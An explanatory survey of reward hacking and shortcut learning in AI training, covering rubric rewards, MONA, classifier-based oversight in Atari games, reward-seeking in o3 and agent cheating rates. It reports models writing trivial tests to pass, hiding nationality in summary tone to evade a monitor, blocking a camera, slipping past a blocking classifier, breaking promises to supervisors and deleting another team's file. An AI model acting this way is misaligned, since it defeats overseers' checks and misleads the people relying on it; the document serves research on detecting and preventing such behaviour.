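Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for a correct dose of medicine, 3 for listing warning signs and −4 for recommending antibiotics without reason. An answer that gives the right dose, lists no warning signs and recommends no antibiotics scores (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. A blank answer scores 4/12 = 0.33 because it also recommends no antibiotics.

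Rubrics can supply a signal where automatic checks provide too little. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a system that retrieves information and writes an answer from it. With sparse rewards, only about 6.5 percent of GRPO groups gave a useful signal. This is a common difficulty with GRPO, because when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, they all have an advantage of zero. A finer reward based on automatic measures of retrieval fixed this but did not solve the task. Of the rewards tested, only the one with an added rubric, distilled from the knowledge of subject experts, improved retrieval at both measured depths.

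A model trained on a rubric will score better on that rubric whether or not its answers improve. The researchers therefore had two language models from different families grade the final answers without the rubric, and these grades improved as well.

Even a small number of expert rubrics can be effective. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training on about 1,000 expert-curated examples raised a model's score by 8.4 percentage points on AdvancedIF, an instruction-following test written by other researchers. The paper also cites a study in which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones with the same grader.

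Because experts are expensive, language models write many of the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models turned reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. The paper reports that the best version of this method improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, compared with training on a single overall grade from a language model.

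### How models exploit a rubric

A rubric can fail because the grader misapplies it or because it leaves something out. To separate these two faults, Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a weak or a strong grader and compared the grader's decisions with those of three more capable models. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three of the more capable models rejected.

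| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, a growing share of the apparent progress was therefore not real. The most common error, in about a third of cases, was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one. An expert can make this error less likely by splitting up such criteria. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

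A stronger grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so adding another claim could earn credit, while a mistake did not lower the score unless a criterion covered it.

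One remedy is to add criteria to the rubric when new faults appear during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a language model compared pairs of answers during training and derived new criteria from them. Models trained this way did better than those trained on the original human-written rubrics alone, even though the evaluation used only the original criteria.

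### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

People often explain why they like or dislike an answer, but ordinary comparisons leave these reasons out. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracted them from a public collection of comments by more than 7,000 people. A language model turned each comment into principles that an answer either satisfies or doesn't, such as "clarity: yes" or "includes inline comments: no". The model had to quote the words in the comment that supported each principle. In a small check by three volunteers, the majority agreed with the result in 88.9 percent of cases.

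They then trained a reward model to predict yes or no for a given prompt, answer and principle. The reward is

log P(yes) − log P(no).

The reward is about 2.2 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and zero if the probability is 0.5. Human feedback then takes nearly the same form as an automatic check, but it can cover any quality that people comment on.

On JudgeBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer, this model scored 76.3 percent. A Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons of the same answers scored 68.9 percent. Wang and colleagues also trained a language model using a slower version that reasons before it decides. This raised the language model's score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6 percent, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5 percent. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning rather than the principles.

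To remove idiosyncratic opinions, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if the other people who commented on the same answer raised a similar one. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. The filter makes the data more reliable but discards any fault that only one person noticed. In the GPT-4o case, only a few testers felt that something was wrong.

### Approval that ignores outcomes

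So far, each answer has been a single action. Language models increasingly work through tasks in many steps, and an early step can then make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it *multi-step reward hacking* when an unwanted strategy needs at least two steps to pay off. Their method is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to choose each action for

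immediate reward + overseer's approval,

and leaves out all later rewards. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight and not from what turned out to earn reward. TAMER also picked the action with the highest predicted approval without adding up later approval, though its purpose was to learn faster.

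Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns reward for passing those tests. The overseer prefers thorough tests, but trivial ones are easier to pass:

| First step | Reward and approval for the tests | Later reward for the program | Ordinary training compares | MONA compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

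Ordinary training favours trivial tests, and MONA favours thorough ones with exactly the same rewards. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a language model. Their approval covered only whether the tests were correct and valid, not whether they were thorough, so MONA merely removed the incentive to write trivial tests. This was enough for its programs to do better on a separate set of good tests than those from ordinary training, even though ordinary training earned more reward.

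In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, almost never caught this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality in the application made little difference to its performance.

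The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but MONA agents did not. Adding noise to the approval meant that agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was a planning length that worked without cheating.

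Approval in MONA is safest when it depends only on what the overseer expects to happen. The more it depends on actual results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating came back.

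### What MONA costs

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised better monitoring first. They expected MONA to become useful once agents could cheat in ways that people can't detect.

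MONA also does not prevent cheating in a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. A model can flatter a user in a single answer too, so MONA would not have prevented the GPT-4o episode.

Somebody also has to provide the approval at every step, and a learned substitute may not be good enough. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested such a substitute in the grid with the camera. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes, while those trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. That version of MONA calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath instead used the difference between the outputs of two classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating. The best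 agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes.

This pilot provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few chances to cheat. The second classifier was also trained on examples of the cheating it was meant to prevent, whereas MONA is intended for cases where the overseer would not recognise the cheating.

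## How can one tell whether the shortcut is gone?

An agent can stop showing a fault without having lost it. The agents in Heath's pilot never cheated, for example, but they rarely got a box into the hole and so had few chances to. A shortcut can survive a correction in four ways:

- Another feature that went together with success takes its place.
- The correction covers only the situations that the expert saw.
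- The environment reward still favours the old behaviour.
- The agent learns what pleases the person or program correcting it.

### Another cue takes over

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied the first of these problems in image classifiers. They made pictures to train models to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In 95 percent of the training pictures, the background matched the type of car, for example an alley behind a sedan. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched the type of car in 95 percent of them.

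The team then corrected for one or both shortcuts by giving extra weight to the groups of pictures on which a model does worst. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the background, the object or both did not match the car.

| Corrected for | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
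| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one shortcut roughly doubled the loss from the other. Three other methods that used the same labels also made the uncorrected shortcut worse, by varying amounts.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simplified linear model. Each feature counts toward a label with weight log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training examples in which the feature pointed to the right label. A background or object that is right 95 percent of the time has a weight of 2.9. If the car's own shape is right 90 percent of the time, its weight is 2.2.

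For a picture with an unusual background and a usual object, the votes add up to 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2, so the model gets it right. Once a correction removes the object's vote, the total is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the model gets it wrong. The background's vote hasn't changed, but the object's vote no longer cancels it. If both are unusual, the correction improves the total from −3.6 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model the worst case never gets worse as a correction covers more shortcuts, even though results on some groups of pictures do. A correction also doesn't have to remove every shortcut, because the model is always right once the true feature's vote exceeds the sum of the remaining shortcuts' votes.

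The correction must not introduce errors. Suppose someone edits the training pictures to give them random backgrounds, and one edit accidentally turns a sedan into a truck but keeps the label "city car". If the object beside the car matches the label in every picture, that object now predicts the labels better than the car does. In a simulation with 1,000 noise-free examples, one such mistake reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero. Penalising large weights made the model more tolerant of mistakes.

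Both studies used classifiers, so they are not evidence that agents replace one shortcut with another. An agent plausibly could, because a policy network also learns which features to rely on, but an agent's choices also affect which situations it learns from. Whether an agent finds a new shortcut also depends on how many other cues it has. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their Pong agent's inputs, little was left to rely on except the ball. An agent that receives the whole screen has many more cues.

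### Situations the expert never saw

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch new agents learn Atari games for about four hours and block every action that would have led to a forbidden outcome. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. The team then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and let it do the blocking for the next 12 to 24 hours. This method prevents mistakes rather than correcting them, but the classifier had the same limitation as many corrections, because it learned only from what happened while the person was watching.

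The agent was not allowed to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong or to shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders. The classifier prevented every violation in both games. The Pong classifier even worked on an agent previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

In the game Road Runner, the agent was not allowed to lose a life on the first level. But it could raise its score by dying at the right time, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The classifier kept deaths rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found a new way of dying for points that the classifier did not block, presumably because it looked different from the training examples. Deaths then rose almost to the rate of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the classifier's 20,000 training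 labels and retrained it.

| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| First classifier | 0.002 |
| Classifier with corrected labels | 0.0001 |

It can take a lot of time to collect enough examples of a fault. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of human work as

time per observation × observations per fault × number of faults needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the agent trying to enter the forbidden zone took about 4.4 hours of the expert's time (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. An expert who wants to correct a rare fault therefore needs to provoke it, for instance by starting the agent in situations where the fault is likely to occur.

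### The old incentive remains

Road Runner also shows what can happen when the environment reward still favours the old behaviour. The agent earned extra points for dying, so it was rewarded for finding a gap in the classifier. In Pong, entering the forbidden zone earned no extra points. But that zone was also much easier to recognise, so comparing the two games doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive.

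A large enough penalty removes the incentive to take the shortcut, but the behaviour may still return. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking the agents after the period of human oversight and only penalised them for breaking the rule. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could win in an episode, so the best policy would never break the rule. The agents still broke it occasionally throughout training.

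In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action kept varying between one in a billion and as much as 0.3. When they switched off learning and had the agent always pick its most likely action, it stopped trying to enter the zone. An agent that has stopped making a mistake produces few new examples of it, so further training can undo what it learned. Testing only one saved copy of the agent can miss this forgetting.

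### Pleasing the corrector

If an agent can represent the person or program that scores it, it may learn to do whatever it expects the scorer to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the scorer rewards the behaviour the developer wants, a reward-seeking agent acts just like one with the intended goal. More varied training may not help, because both agents earn the same reward in every new task.

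To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its scorer. They trained two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the scorer rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by using a certain tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

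They applied this method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the scorer rewards finishing | Believes the scorer rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Someone who tested the late version only when it believed honesty was rewarded would have found it fairly honest. But its honesty depended heavily on that belief, much more than the early version's did. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

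Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 tests, later versions followed the scorer's supposed preference more strongly when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When two of those other preferences conflicted with each other, the results changed little during training, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards the scorer's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

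The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. The study did not correct a known fault and then test whether the model was only pleasing its corrector, but it does show why language models need such a test.

A game-playing agent that receives only the screen cannot tell who is judging it, but it can still learn to play the way its corrector likes. The Pong agent trained by Jiang and colleagues may have done this when it adopted a style that looked right to people but won fewer points.

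### Break the correlation

The most direct test is to change the environment so that the shortcut no longer works, then measure whether the agent still performs well. The Pong test with an invisible opponent did this for one game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did it for 17 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using an enlarged version of the HackAtari collection.

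They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, because if an agent does worse in a harder game, the difficulty could explain it. In their version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. In Frostbite, the ice blocks that the player jumps on no longer move, and in Space Invaders, the shields are 1 or 3 pixels further to the right.

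About 130 people each learned one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. They did better on the changed version in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, whose changed version had a new maze. They always played the changed version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. IMPALA, the deep learning agent that adapted best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents did worse. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels handled colour changes well, but most changes to the rules or to how objects move still caused large drops in performance. Agents with readable decision trees, like those of Delfosse and colleagues, lost the least, about 20 percent over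 the full set of variations.

In the earlier HackAtari study, the PPO agents' margin over random play in Pong fell by 79 percent when they faced the lazy opponent. High scores can hide such a loss. IMPALA, for example, still scored above the human expert level on average in the changed games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. The drops in performance show that the agents' skill depends on details that people can do without, but they don't show which details. An agent that has never seen a parked car might fail in Freeway only because the situation is unfamiliar. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, so part of a drop there could come from the faulty reward. To identify a specific shortcut, an expert has to change one feature at a time and check that an agent trained on the changed version can master it.

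A test also covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that avoiding known shortcuts does not prove that a model uses the right features. Li and colleagues discovered a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where many of the training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When the researchers added a watermark to every test picture, models lost 10.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, and one common model's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent.

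### Train again, and train longer

One corrected agent is weak evidence that a correction works. Training involves chance, such as the network's random starting values, so the same correction may remove a shortcut in one run and leave it in another. Suppose it fails in 20 percent of runs. A researcher who tries three runs would then have a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of seeing no failures and missing the problem. With 14 runs, that chance falls to about 4 percent.

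Repeating the correction on copies of the faulty agent tests whether it reliably removes a shortcut the agent has already learned. Training new agents from scratch with the corrected inputs or reward instead tests whether the shortcut would develop again.

Training should also continue for longer than the correction took. The Road Runner agent needed 16 million frames to find its new way of dying, and the repaired reward for insulin dosing also failed only after extended training. No fixed length can rule out a later failure, but a test should cover at least as much training as the agent will receive in use. Because an agent can forget a correction and later relearn it, the expert should test copies saved throughout training, not only the last one.

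### How often do current models cheat?

The closest thing to a regular check for language-model agents is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

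The rates for Claude and Grok below come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

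Cheating is therefore rare in some current models and very common in others, even among models from the same company. The rates compare finished models, so they can't show whether a particular correction worked. That would require measuring one model before and after the correction. Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, which would make the cheating rates misleadingly low.

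Even a careful measurement can miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search records of agents' work for cheating, which it defines as doing something the rules forbid or going beyond what the task allows. Because this monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

### A test plan for one correction

Suppose an agent that learned Pong from pixels follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. An expert corrects the agent by naming better actions as it plays against the lazy opponent, which stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The expert wants to know whether the agent now follows the ball.

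The share of incoming balls that the agent returns is a better measure than points, which also depend on how well the opponent plays. A program can count the returned balls, so the result doesn't depend on whether the expert likes the agent's style.

Next, the expert needs versions of the game that were not used in the correction. One could hide the opponent and another could make it move at random. The expert also needs two kinds of agent for comparison. A copy of the original agent gets the same amount of practice against the lazy opponent but no corrections, because practice alone might remove the shortcut. Other agents train in each version from scratch, which shows how well an agent can do there.

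The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Opponent | Original agent | Practice only | Corrected agent | Trained there from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Lazy, used for the corrections | 35% | 60% | 92% | 95% |
| Invisible, kept for testing | 10% | 15% | 40% | 94% |
| Random, kept for testing | 15% | 20% | 45% | 95% |

The corrections helped, since the corrected agent does much better than the one that only practised. But they worked mainly in the situation where the expert gave them. The agent has learned to ignore a stationary paddle but still depends on a moving one. The expert could add corrections from games against the random opponent. Those games would then no longer be an independent test, so the expert would need a new one, such as games against an opponent that moves in the opposite direction to the ball.

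Suppose the agent returns over 90 percent of balls in every version after this second round. Four checks remain:

1. *Other cues.* The expert changes the colours, the speed of the ball and the position of the score display, one at a time. A large drop would suggest that the agent now relies on that feature, provided that an agent trained with the change copes well.
2. *Other runs.* The expert repeats the whole correction on 14 copies of the original agent with different random seeds, and looks at the worst result as well as the average. If one copy still follows the paddle, the correction is unreliable even if the average is high.
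3. *The old incentive.* In ordinary Pong, following the paddle still wins nearly as many points as following the ball, so the reward gives the agent little reason to keep its new habit. The expert lets the corrected agents continue training in ordinary Pong for several times as long as the correction took, and repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the shortcut returns, some games against the other opponents have to remain part of training.
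4. *The corrector.* This agent receives only the game screen, so it can't behave differently when the expert is judging it. If it were a language model, the expert would also have to change what it believes its scorer rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and check that its behaviour stays the same.
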